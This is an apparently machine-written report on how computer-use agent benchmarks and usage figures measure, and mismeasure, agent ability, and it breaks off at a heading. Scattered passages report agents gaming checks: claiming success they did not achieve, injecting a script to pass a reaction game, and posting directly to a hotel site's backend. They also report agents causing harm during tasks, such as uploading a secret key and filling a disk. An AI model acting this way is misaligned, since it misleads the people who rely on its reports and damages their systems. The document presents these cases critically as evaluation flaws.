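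A third audit included attempts marked as successes. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, ran an AI verifier on 814 recorded attempts from OSWorld, WebArena and AndroidWorld. The verifier's verdict differed from the official one in 81 cases. A second AI model, which saw neither verdict, agreed with the verifier in 51 of those cases, including 37 of the 57 from OSWorld. If the second model was right, at least 6% of the official verdicts were wrong, but no person checked its decisions.

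### The people behind the 72% baseline

Xie and colleagues tested students who were new to the software, and the students completed 267 of OSWorld's 369 tasks (72.36%). Their median time was 112 seconds, but a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI suspects that the students spent much of the extra time learning unfamiliar programs, such as the image editor GIMP.

The baseline therefore measures how well capable newcomers perform, but *Checking in on AI-2027* calls a score of about 70% "essentially at parity with skilled human computer use".

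A low human score can also be mistaken for evidence that tasks are impossible. Students scored 78% on WebArena, but many of their failures were their own mistakes, and a second group of students completed 88% of the tasks in its sample. *WebATLAS* (2025) nevertheless infers from the 78% score that many WebArena tasks cannot be done.

Small leads over the baseline mean very little. If we treat OSWorld's tasks as a random sample of similar work, the standard error of the human score is

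√(0.7236 × 0.2764 / 369) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. That gives a 95% range of roughly 68% to 77%, before allowing for differences between testers. Agent S3's 72.6% in December 2025 was ahead of the students by less than one task.

The success rate also doesn't measure how many steps or how much time an agent needs. *ComponentBench* (2026) compared agents with people on the same tasks and found that Gemini 3 Flash completed 95.2% in one set-up, but only 56.1% within the number of steps a person needed. Even this comparison favoured the agent, because one of its steps could contain up to four actions. The fastest set-up still took 3.7 times as long as people did, which matters when someone is waiting for the result but may not matter for a job that runs overnight.

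Comparisons of human completion times can also mislead. *OS-Omni* reports that its tasks take people a mean of 201 seconds, 1.8 times OSWorld's median of 112 seconds. OSWorld's mean is probably well above its median because some of its tasks take 15 minutes, so the real difference may be much smaller. For *OSWorld 2.0*, two annotators estimated a time range for each task, and the benchmark uses the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one annotator chose 10 to 30 minutes and the other 2 to 5 hours, the recorded time would be about 65 minutes, which is outside both ranges.

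Better standards for human baselines exist. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and how uncertain the result is.

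A more representative baseline might not be harder to beat. Ordinary adults might well score lower on OSWorld than computer science students, while professionals who use the programs every day would probably score higher. An agent could outperform one group but not the other, so "above human" is a weak claim without details of who was tested and under what conditions.

### What an 85% score could mean

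Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 10 of them so badly broken that passing or failing them reveals nothing about ability. An agent scores 85%. Its success rate on the 90 sound tasks depends on what happened with the other 10:

| Broken tasks the agent passed | Sound tasks it completed | Success rate on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 of 90 | 94% |
| 5 | 80 of 90 | 89% |
| 10 | 75 of 90 | 83% |

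An agent in the first row fails one in 18 sound tasks and an agent in the last row fails one in six, but both have the same headline score. The difference in failure rates would matter to anyone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised.

Broken tasks also affect the comparison with people. If people scored 72% and failed all the broken tasks, they completed 80% of the sound ones. If the agent passed all the broken tasks, perhaps because it had trained on similar ones and learned what the graders accept, its real lead would be 3 points instead of 13. If only the people passed them, its lead would be 26 points. Both extremes are unlikely, but the first seems more plausible because people new to the benchmark have no chance to learn what its graders accept.

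The highest official OSWorld score, 90.2%, suggests that agents pass some faulty tasks, because no agent could score above 90% if a tenth of the tasks were impossible. XLANG Lab may also have repaired some of the faulty tasks since Epoch AI's review.

### Which predictions suffer most

Faults on this scale are too small to explain the rise in the best OSWorld scores from 12% to more than 85%, but they matter much more for predictions of when agents will reach a given score. The human baseline alone has a range of about nine points. In 2025 the best scores rose by roughly three points a month, and at that pace the range makes the date of "human level" uncertain by about three months. Scores rise more slowly near the top of the scale, so the same range makes the date more uncertain there.

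Rankings of agents with similar scores are also unreliable, as the reversal between Operator and Claude shows. The difficulty ranking of the hardest tasks is unreliable too, because a task that every agent fails may be broken.

As scores rise, broken tasks can make up a larger share of an agent's failures, so explanations of what holds agents back become less reliable. In the 100-task example, broken tasks account for at most 10 of the 88 failures (11%) of an agent that scores 12%, but could account for up to 10 of the 15 failures (67%) of an agent that scores 85%. Researchers who study a strong agent's remaining failures therefore need to check the tasks first, or they may mistake faults in the benchmark for weaknesses in the agent.

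Code can do much of the work in about 45% of OSWorld tasks, which makes the overall score a less reliable predictor of how well an agent will do elsewhere, even when every task works. Out of every 100 tasks, an agent that passed all 45 of these would need to pass only 40 of the other 55 to score 85%. That is a 73% success rate on the tasks that depend most on the screen and mouse, and it is the more useful figure for someone whose software has no other interface.

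## Tests on live websites and with real users

Even an accurate benchmark score may not predict how well an agent handles websites that change every week or requests that weren't written as tests. Since 2024, researchers have checked this by running agents on live sites and letting people set the tasks. Companies have also begun publishing how many people use their agents.

### WebVoyager and the 90% scores

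*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected over 2,000 tasks from real websites in 31 domains. Agents worked on saved copies of the pages, so they could only follow the route that a human demonstrator had taken. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 15 live sites, including Amazon, Booking and GitHub. The researchers rewrote some Mind2Web tasks by hand and used GPT-4 Turbo to generate many more, for a total of 643. In one task, the agent has to find the price of a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4. The benchmark excludes sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA.

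The agent introduced with the WebVoyager benchmark completed 59.1% of its tasks. Within about a year, the developers of two other agents, OpenAI's Operator and Browser Use, each reported success rates close to 90%.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, suspected that WebVoyager's tasks were too easy. They built a simple agent that searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It never used the website's menus, filters or forms, but it completed 51% of a sample of 100 tasks.

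The grading was also too generous. WebVoyager's automatic grader, a language model, reads the agent's final answer as well as its last screenshots, so an agent could pass by claiming to have done something it hadn't. The WebVoyager paper reported that the grader agreed with people 85.3% of the time on the paper's own agent. When Xue and colleagues tried the method with GPT-4o on five other agents, agreement averaged 73.9%.

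The 51% result shows that WebVoyager was a poor test of navigating websites, which is what people took its scores to measure. A person who wants the price of a protection plan, though, may not care whether the agent found it through Google.

### Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues then built a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They first checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions, less than two years after publication. They kept or rewrote 191 of the old tasks, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones. The simple search agent completed 22% of a sample of these tasks, and 3% of the hard ones, which take a person at least 11 steps.

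At least two people graded every attempt by six agents, and a third settled disagreements. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four completed between 28.0% and 30.7%, and the best of them was SeeAct, from early 2024.

In Xue and colleagues' test, Operator scored nearly 30 points lower than it had on WebVoyager, and Browser Use, at 30.0%, scored nearly 60 points lower. The two agents had looked equally good on WebVoyager, but their scores on this test were far apart. Some of the drop came from the rules, because Xue and colleagues started each agent on a particular website and told it not to use Google.

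More than half of Operator's errors (57.7%) involved filters and sorting. It often overlooked a price limit or a date, or entered the wrong range.

### How long the gap lasted

It took about 11 months for an agent to score above 90% on the new test. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gave that model's score as 92.8% using screenshots alone, compared with 70.9% for the agent mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists scores that human reviewers have checked:

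| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 77.1% | 71.3% | 55.4% | 69.0% |
| Yutori's Navigator n1 (November 2025 preview) | 90.1% | 76.2% | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Yutori's Navigator n1.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.3% |
| Hark Handoff | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 97.7% |

Hark's agent, which led Yutori's list in August 2026, failed seven tasks, all of medium length. In 2025, the number of steps a person needed to complete a task had been a good predictor of its difficulty for agents, but this was no longer true for Hark's agent.

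Developers pay $3,500 for human grading of a full set of attempts and choose which agents to submit, so weak results may never appear. Grading methods also differ, and Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* warns that human reviewers and AI graders can give the same agent different scores. In Xue and colleagues' study, an AI grader built on GPT-4o gave Operator 71.8%, while human reviewers gave it 61.3%. The tasks have also been public since 2025. OSU NLP's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, which the benchmark's creators run, asks developers not to train on them, but that is hard to enforce.

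None of this is likely to explain a rise from 61% to 97%. A bigger limitation is that many of the tasks only involve finding something, such as full-time legal jobs in San Diego County above a certain salary. *ClawBench* (2026) covers 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, including tasks that require the agent to submit information, and blocks unintended real-world effects. Leading models of early 2026 did substantially worse on it than on older web benchmarks. Agents can still have difficulty changing something on a site that they can search well.

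### Computer Agent Arena

Researchers had chosen all of these tasks, whereas *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users choose their own. A user picks a Windows or Ubuntu desktop, uploads files or opens websites, and types a request. Two anonymous agents attempt it at the same time on identical virtual machines. The user watches recordings of both, marks each result as correct, partially correct or wrong, and votes for the better agent or a tie. The site identifies the agents only after the vote.

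The study collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after removing duplicates, off-topic requests and technical failures. They came from 1,058 people, 821 of them paid participants and 237 members of the public.

To turn votes into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength β. The probability that agent A beats agent B is

e<sup>β<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>β<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>β<sub>B</sub></sup>).

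A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Claude Sonnet 4 leads Operator by 103 points, so it should win about 64% of their contests, excluding ties.

Five of the 12 agents also had a place in the study's comparison with OSWorld:

| Agent | Arena rating | Attempts users marked correct | OSWorld rank among these five |
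|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% | 2 |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 35.8% | 5 |

The paper describes "striking ranking reversals" between the Arena and older benchmarks, but for these five agents the two orders are very similar. They agree on nine of the ten possible pairs, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5 change places. (A chart in the paper puts Operator ahead of UI-TARS-1.5, contrary to the ratings. On that version they agree on eight.)

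Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Operator both scored higher in the Arena than they had on the repaired OSWorld, so the users' tasks were not harder overall for these agents. This is a little surprising, because an AI classifier judged only 20.7% of a sample of 1,000 user tasks to be similar to OSWorld's. Users may have graded more leniently than OSWorld's scripts.

The clearest reversal was CoAct-1, an agent that could write code as well as click. It had scored about 60% on the repaired OSWorld, but Arena users marked only 41.8% of its attempts correct, and it came fifth. With just 110 votes, the margin of error is about nine points, too small to explain the difference. CoAct-1 did well on technical requests such as debugging. On everyday requests, it often used code when the mouse would have worked better, a habit that had helped it on OSWorld because many tasks there can be scripted.

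Users mostly preferred whichever agent got the task right. When both succeeded, neither speed nor the number of steps had a consistent effect on the vote. The older benchmarks did not include a user whom agents could ask questions. In these tests, agents that asked one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many, although this may partly reflect which agents tended to ask.

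### From Operator to Muse

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 and ChatGPT agent that July. Use on a much larger scale followed in 2026. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it proactively helps people meet their goals. OpenAI has since launched competing personal agents called Dots.

In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse in a month and a half. About 25% of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, used it on any given day. A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* had cited internal data showing that more than 4 million people used Muse each week in some way, but only a little over 3 million gave it at least one prompt. These counts can differ because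 an agent that acts on its own initiative can have users who don't prompt it.

Setting up an account shows interest and daily use suggests that people find Muse useful, but purchases are closer to evidence of completed tasks. Zuckerberg said that more than a quarter of people using Muse shopped with it, that the average purchase was over $200, and that Meta had to ask the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week. So Muse was completing many purchases, but these figures don't show how many attempts failed, how often it bought the wrong thing or how much help it needed. Meta also has a commercial interest in the shopping figures, since it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*.

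Muse's popularity is also weak evidence that it can use a screen and mouse well. People link it to their email, calendar and bank accounts through connectors, which can let an agent access a service directly, without clicking.

Success rates from practical work are much rarer than user numbers. OpenAI quotes a customer that tested GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 websites for paying property tax and homeowners' association fees. The customer reported that the model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time, compared with 73% to 79% for earlier models, and on every site within three attempts. If each site counts as one task, first-attempt failures fell from around 7,000 to 1,500. OpenAI chose this quotation to promote its product, but it includes the number of sites, a success rate and a comparison with older models, and Meta has provided none of these for Muse.

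### The dispute over usefulness

Steelman Labs, a startup developing an alternative kind of agent, argued in July 2026 that high scores had misled people. It called agents unreliable, slow and expensive, and said people could still do the work more easily themselves. It also said the popular benchmarks mostly used static pages with clean text, unlike the interfaces people really use.

Its most interesting complaint is that agents avoid the interface. Asked to book a hotel suite in OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the address where the site sends reservations, and sent one there directly. This worked on a test site, but a real hotel's site might block the request, or the agent might skip a step the page enforces. Steelman Labs also points to WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that need quick reactions and precise mouse control. People complete over 95% of them,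 far more than models do.

The early evidence on cost and speed supports the critics. Operator used 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the Online-Mind2Web tasks it completed, and took up to 44 minutes on difficult ones. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran the same 300 tasks with 12 models. Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% for $1,577, or about $13 per success, while SeeAct with GPT-5 completed 42.3% for $171, or about $1.35 per success. According to the project's *Online Mind2Web* page, a counting error doubled some of the costs, but even half of $13 would be expensive for a task such as finding a recipe.

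Later models closed many of these gaps. OpenAI's customer reported that GPT-5.4 finished sessions about three times as fast as earlier models and used about 70% fewer tokens (the units of text that set the price). By December 2026, leading agents could do the Artificial Analysis office tasks almost perfectly, in one case for 17 cents per attempt. The best agents also now do well on the hard Online-Mind2Web tasks, where Operator was weak.

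Steelman Labs, however, published its criticism four months after GPT-5.4 came out, so the criticism wasn't just about old models. Its main evidence comes from long jobs, while the reply relies largely on short tasks with clear goals. The criticism and the reply can both be right, because an agent may be very useful for paying a bill and still not be worth using for a day's work.

Usefulness also depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task takes *t* minutes by hand, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes *c* minutes. If the agent fails, the person does the task anyway. With a success rate of *p*, the expected time is c + (1 − p)t, so the agent saves time only if

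p > c / t.

If a task takes a person ten minutes, and instructing the agent and checking its work take two, a 30% success rate is enough to save time on average. If instructing and checking take eight minutes, the agent needs to succeed more than 80% of the time. This assumes that the person catches every failure and that failures do no harm, which is reasonable when the agent is finding a recipe but not when it is spending $200.

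### What people choose to ask

Evidence from real users is also biased, because people tend to ask for what they think will work. Someone who doubts that an agent can file a tax return won't ask it to, so the failure never appears in the data. Agents can therefore have a high success rate in everyday use and still do poorly on work that people would like to hand over.

Researchers narrow the range further. The Arena study removed requests that needed internet accounts, payments or system-level changes such as rebooting, and Online-Mind2Web excluded sites with strong bot protection. These precautions are sensible, but a personal agent that shops and reads email depends on accounts and payments, and the Arena results provide little evidence of how reliably agents handle them.

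Retention can also rise without the agent getting better, because dissatisfied users drop out. Zuckerberg said that among Muse's earliest adopters, retention seemed to improve the longer they used it. Imagine 100 users, half with tasks that suit the agent and half without. Each week, 95% of the first group and 50% of the second stay. Overall weekly retention is 72.5% in the first week, 79.5% in the second and 85.2% in the third, because the second group makes up a shrinking share of the remaining users.

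The bias can also hide progress. If people give an agent harder tasks as they come to trust it, its success rate in daily use may stay level while its abilities improve. A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, even if users would not have chosen those tasks themselves.

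## Harder successor benchmarks as a check on earlier scores

A new benchmark can also help show what an older score meant. In mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in the repaired version of OSWorld. That might have meant it could operate a desktop in general, or only that it could do tasks lasting about two minutes, or only that it could do such tasks on Ubuntu Linux. Benchmarks with longer tasks, more programs or other operating systems help distinguish between these possibilities.

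### How OSWorld 2.0 works

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 on 26 June 2026, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Mengqi Yuan, who helped build it, said in a talk on the new benchmark that the old one was "nearly saturated" even though agents were clearly not that good at real work.

The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as before. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls (requests to the computer, such as a click or a command) per task, up from about 30. XLANG Lab kept only tasks whose steps depend on one another, rather than short jobs strung together. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the 108 tasks. Language models also proposed some tasks, but these tended to use unrealistic files and join unrelated operations.

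To avoid depending on live websites, XLANG Lab built its own versions of 31 sites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. Controlling the sites also lets the lab change a task while the agent is working, as it does in ten tasks, for example by having a new message arrive. Six tasks test whether the agent asks about missing or inconsistent information, which it can do by questioning a simulated user, a language model that knows only a few facts about the task. These are the most novel parts of the benchmark, but they affect only a small share of its tasks.

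When the agent finishes, the grader checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Yuan said the checkpoints are weighted differently, so an agent may earn little for entering a name correctly and much more for getting the fact on which the whole task depends. A language model judges things that a script can't, such as whether an edited picture looks right, and these judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. A task counts as fully complete only if every checkpoint passes.

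### An expense claim in 493 steps

The main worked example in *OSWorld 2.0* is a reimbursement claim. The user attended an AI conference, gave a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim the registration fee, flights and accommodation. The agent starts with the reimbursement guidelines open, along with browser tabs for email, the bank and the claims system.

The agent read the guidelines first. By step 9 it had found the account codes the form requires, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It then went through the inbox for receipts. At step 102 it opened one for four nights in Menlo Park. The receipt listed $1,846.00 for the nights, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in taxes, and the agent had to pick out the total of $2,353.99.

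At step 139 the agent opened an old claim to find the user's employee number, which appeared nowhere else. At step 249 it filtered the bank transactions for travel and matched two flights and two stays to the receipts. It then wrote a short Python program to assemble three Word documents of evidence. By step 290 it was filling in the claim form. At step 492, just short of the 500-step limit, it submitted a report with five expense lines.

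The expense claim scored 0.76 out of 1 because the agent made small mistakes about the location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. An accounts department might well have sent the claim back for these errors, and under the stricter measure the task counts as failed.

### The first results

| Model | Fully completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
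| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |

The 83.5% therefore did not mean that Opus 4.8 could operate a desktop in general. The very long tasks don't account for the whole drop. When XLANG Lab broke down four models' results by task length, none of the four completed more than 24% of the 25 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. These tasks are still much longer than the old ones and differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from length.

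GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks, so partial scores can't replace completion rates, even for ranking models. Completed tasks were also expensive, at about $350 each for Opus 4.8 and about $200 each for GPT-5.5 (the cost per task divided by the completion rate).

Two annotators completed every task during quality checks, so people can do the tasks. But XLANG Lab's main results don't include a human success rate, which is needed to tell when agents reach human level on this benchmark.

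### Explaining the failures

XLANG Lab concluded that agents could generally click and write code but lost track of what the job required. In one task, the agent fills in a purchase-order form while a manager keeps changing the rules in the team chat. One message makes an exception for a camera. Another raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different supplier. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed an approval. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a row it should have left alone.

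Some agents also guessed when they should have asked. In one visa application task, the user's bank certificate shows $12,000 but the programme costs $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the application without the missing evidence. Opus 4.7 asked for a new certificate but lost points because of a fault in how the grader compared answers.

Agents rarely went back over their work. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

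This account is plausible, but the evidence in *OSWorld 2.0* is messier than the summary. XLANG Lab labelled the problems in each model's 108 attempts, and one attempt could have several labels:

| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early or wrongly reported success | 83% | 80% | 75% |
| Trouble finding things on the screen | 20% | 46% | 61% |
| Possible mismatch with the environment or grader | 43% | 40% | 31% |

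A label doesn't mean the problem caused the failure. Still, Opus 4.7 had trouble with grounding in nearly half its attempts, which is evidence against the view that basic control is a minor issue. GPT-5.5 may have had less trouble because it often avoided the screen, using code, files or direct requests in 95% of its attempts. If many of the mismatches in the last row are real faults, agents did better than their completion rates suggest.

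XLANG Lab also says that agents are weakest when they have to recover or keep track of information that the instruction doesn't give them. It based this on judging whether each attempt ran into a particular difficulty and failed because of it. The raw scores show a different pattern. Opus 4.7's partial score was 52.5% on tasks with many items to track, but 43.9% on tasks that needed visual precision. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each fully completed three of the ten tasks that change partway through, which is higher than either model's overall completion rate. XLANG Lab warns that raw scores also reflect unrelated failures and shortcuts. With so few tasks, neither method is enough to establish which weakness matters most.

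An agent can also get full marks while doing harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks for a coding project that it uploaded with a secret key still in the files. Another agent saw that the disk had about 398 MB left, then filled the disk by downloading 372 MB of audio.

### Tasks that people find easy

XLANG Lab compared people's estimated times with the average partial scores of five models. It called a task hard for agents if that average was below 30% and easy if it was above 70%.

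| Time for a person | Hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Longer tasks were harder for agents too, but only 11.1% of the tasks in the shortest group were easy for them. The percentages for that group are all multiples of one ninth, so it probably contains only nine or eighteen tasks. The average also includes some weak models.

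One cause of failure is timing. In a hotel-booking task, an advertisement drifts around the page and covers the results. A person follows it with the mouse and closes it. An agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is, and clicks after the button has moved. More reasoning makes this worse if it delays the click. Opus 4.7 did get past the advertisement in one attempt.

Some agents also get around such tasks. In a game that requires quick reactions, GPT-5.5 added a script to the page that read the picture and pressed the keys. The model passed, but the result does not show whether it can react to a moving screen.

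### Later scores and the two measures

Higher scores appeared within weeks. By 10 July, Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* page listed a partial score of 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Simular, which had helped create the benchmark, reported a partial score of 73.0% for its agent Sai.

Some readers took these scores for completion rates. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, called Sai's figure a success rate and wrote that roughly three-quarters of the tasks could be done without human intervention. According to Steel.dev, which tracks published results, Sai fully completed 28.25% of the tasks, or about 30 of 108, so someone would have to finish or redo nearly 80.

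The table gives the two measures separately, and scores should be compared only within a column.

| System | Partial score | Fully completed | Who ran the test, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
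| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | Not listed | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Google, offline tasks only |

Even within a column, many comparisons are rough. Snorkel AI helped create the benchmark, so its runs are not fully independent, and most other scores come from developers testing their own systems. XLANG Lab changed the tasks and grading in August, and the offline set leaves out tasks that need the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol has partial scores of 62.6%, 62.7% and 65.7%, depending on who tested it and on which tasks.

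The highest full-completion score is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Steel.dev notes that the run behind the card's score used modified tasks and grading. Snorkel AI's article on Yuan's talk, *OSWorld 2.0*, gives a higher figure for Fable 5.1, more than 45% of tasks fully completed. Muse Spark 1.3 has the best score among the runs with no such changes noted, at 32.0%.

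The step limit affects some models far more than others. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows Opus 4.7's partial score rising from 20.3% with 150 steps to 49.1% with 500. GPT-5.5's rose only from 46.7% to 49.5%, partly because it could put several actions into one step.

Agents have also become faster. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said the model could fill in forms and move between web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* estimates that the model takes about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. People take a median of 1.6 hours, but that is the time to complete the task, whereas OpenAI reports only a partial score for Astra.

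In late November, Steel.dev had no results for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best published full-completion scores were about three months old. The strongest public models may already do considerably better.

### More programs, and other operating systems

OSWorld 2.0 changed many things at once. Two other benchmarks of 2026 give a better idea of which changes matter.

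Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WindowsWorld*, concentrated on moving between programs. They used language models to write tasks for 16 kinds of worker, such as accountants and software engineers, and people then checked them. Of the 181 tasks, 78% involve at least two programs. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 20.4% of them:

| Type of task | Completed |
|---|---|
| One program | 35.9% |
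| Several programs in sequence | 17.5% |
| Several programs, with decisions along the way | 14.0% |
| Impossible tasks the agent should reject | 16.7% |

Tasks that use more programs are usually longer, so Li and colleagues also compared one-program and multi-program tasks that an expert could do in about 11 steps. Success fell from 46.2% with one program to 14.3% with several, which suggests that switching between programs is difficult in itself. The samples must have been small, since the benchmark has only 39 one-program tasks.

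The overall scores in *WindowsWorld* are less convincing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed no tasks when working from screenshots, not even single-program tasks with a 15-step limit. It had scored 42.9% on OSWorld with the same number of steps. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to poor reading of the screen, but the set-up could also have caused it, for example if the model gave coordinates on a different scale from the one the test expected.

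*OS-Omni* tests what happens when the operating system changes. Its first version, from November 2026, has 48 tasks on each of six platforms and 12 more that combine a desktop with an Android phone. The tasks take people a little over three minutes on average, much closer to the length of tasks in the old OSWorld than in its successor.

| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
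|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and phone together | 83.3% | 58.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% |

In the Linux row, leading models scored between 85% and 96% on new tasks by different authors, so their high OSWorld scores can't have come mainly from learning its particular tasks or graders. But the high scores carried over poorly to Apple's systems, even though people did about as well there as on Linux. Phones have controls that desktops lack, such as picker wheels. The tests also require Apple hardware, which may have limited how much agents practised on them.

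The OSWorld scores therefore predicted agents' performance well for short tasks on Linux, less well for short tasks on other systems, and poorly for long tasks.

### Whether compound tasks are still the hardest

Agents scored lowest on MiniWoB's compound tasks in 2017 but had mastered many of them by 2022, so the finding did not last in that narrow sense.

A looser version of the claim has held up better. Long tasks with many dependent parts were still the hardest for agents in 2026, and *WindowsWorld* found that agents did much worse when a task used several programs, even when the number of steps was about the same. But agents can also do badly on work that stays in one program. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent had to use FreeCAD, a design program, to model a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. After 202 steps it had produced a recognisable bracket with the wrong main diameter, and it scored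 0.35 out of 1.

*OS-Omni* has a clearer exception. In 12 of its tasks, the agent must prepare a file on a phone, move it to a desktop, build a document there and send results back. Claude Opus 5.5 completed ten of them, the same share as people, and scored lower than that on each individual platform except Linux. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the old pattern, scoring lower on the combined tasks than their averages on the six platforms. Astra completed three fewer of the combined tasks than Opus, and each task is worth 8.3 points.

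The label "compound" is therefore useful for flagging tasks that current agents may fail, but it poorly predicts which tasks will stay difficult. It refers to whatever combination of steps agents can't yet manage, which used to be typing a password and pressing a button and is now reconciling a bank statement with an inbox.

### How fast the successors are filling up

Agents have not clearly approached the maximum score faster on the harder benchmarks than on the ones they replaced. On live websites, agents' scores rose from about 60% to about 90% in roughly a year on both WebVoyager and its harder successor, Online-Mind2Web.

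Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen roughly as fast as they did on the original OSWorld, or slightly faster. The original gained about three points a month in its first nine months. On OSWorld 2.0, the best full-completion score rose from 20.6% at the benchmark's release to 32.0% by 3 September, or about five points a month. But Claude Opus 4.8, which set the first score, had already come out in May, and counting from then, the pace was roughly three or four points a month. Fable 5.1 scored 41.7%, but Anthropic had changed the tasks and grading, so that score is not good evidence of acceleration.

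The clearer change is that agents now start with higher scores on new benchmarks. The best score first reported was 12.2% on OSWorld, 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 68.5% on *OS-Omni*, where it was already 89% of the human score. Artificial Analysis found that top models had reached 98% on its office tasks before it could publish them as a benchmark. Tasks that are fair, checkable and still beyond the best agents have become harder to write, and most of these take hours or use software that agents have had little practice with.

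*OS-Omni* expects its tasks to saturate and to leak into training data, so it plans to release new sets of 300 tasks, each harder than the last. That should keep the benchmark useful for ranking agents. But scores on the second set won't be comparable with scores on the first, so any forecast of an OS-Omni score will have to name the version.

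## Extrapolating from the length of tasks

OSWorld scores were a poor guide to how agents would do on work that takes a person hours. A forecaster who knew how quickly success falls as tasks get longer might have done better. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed the best-known method for estimating this decline. It converts a model's scores into a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

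### The formula

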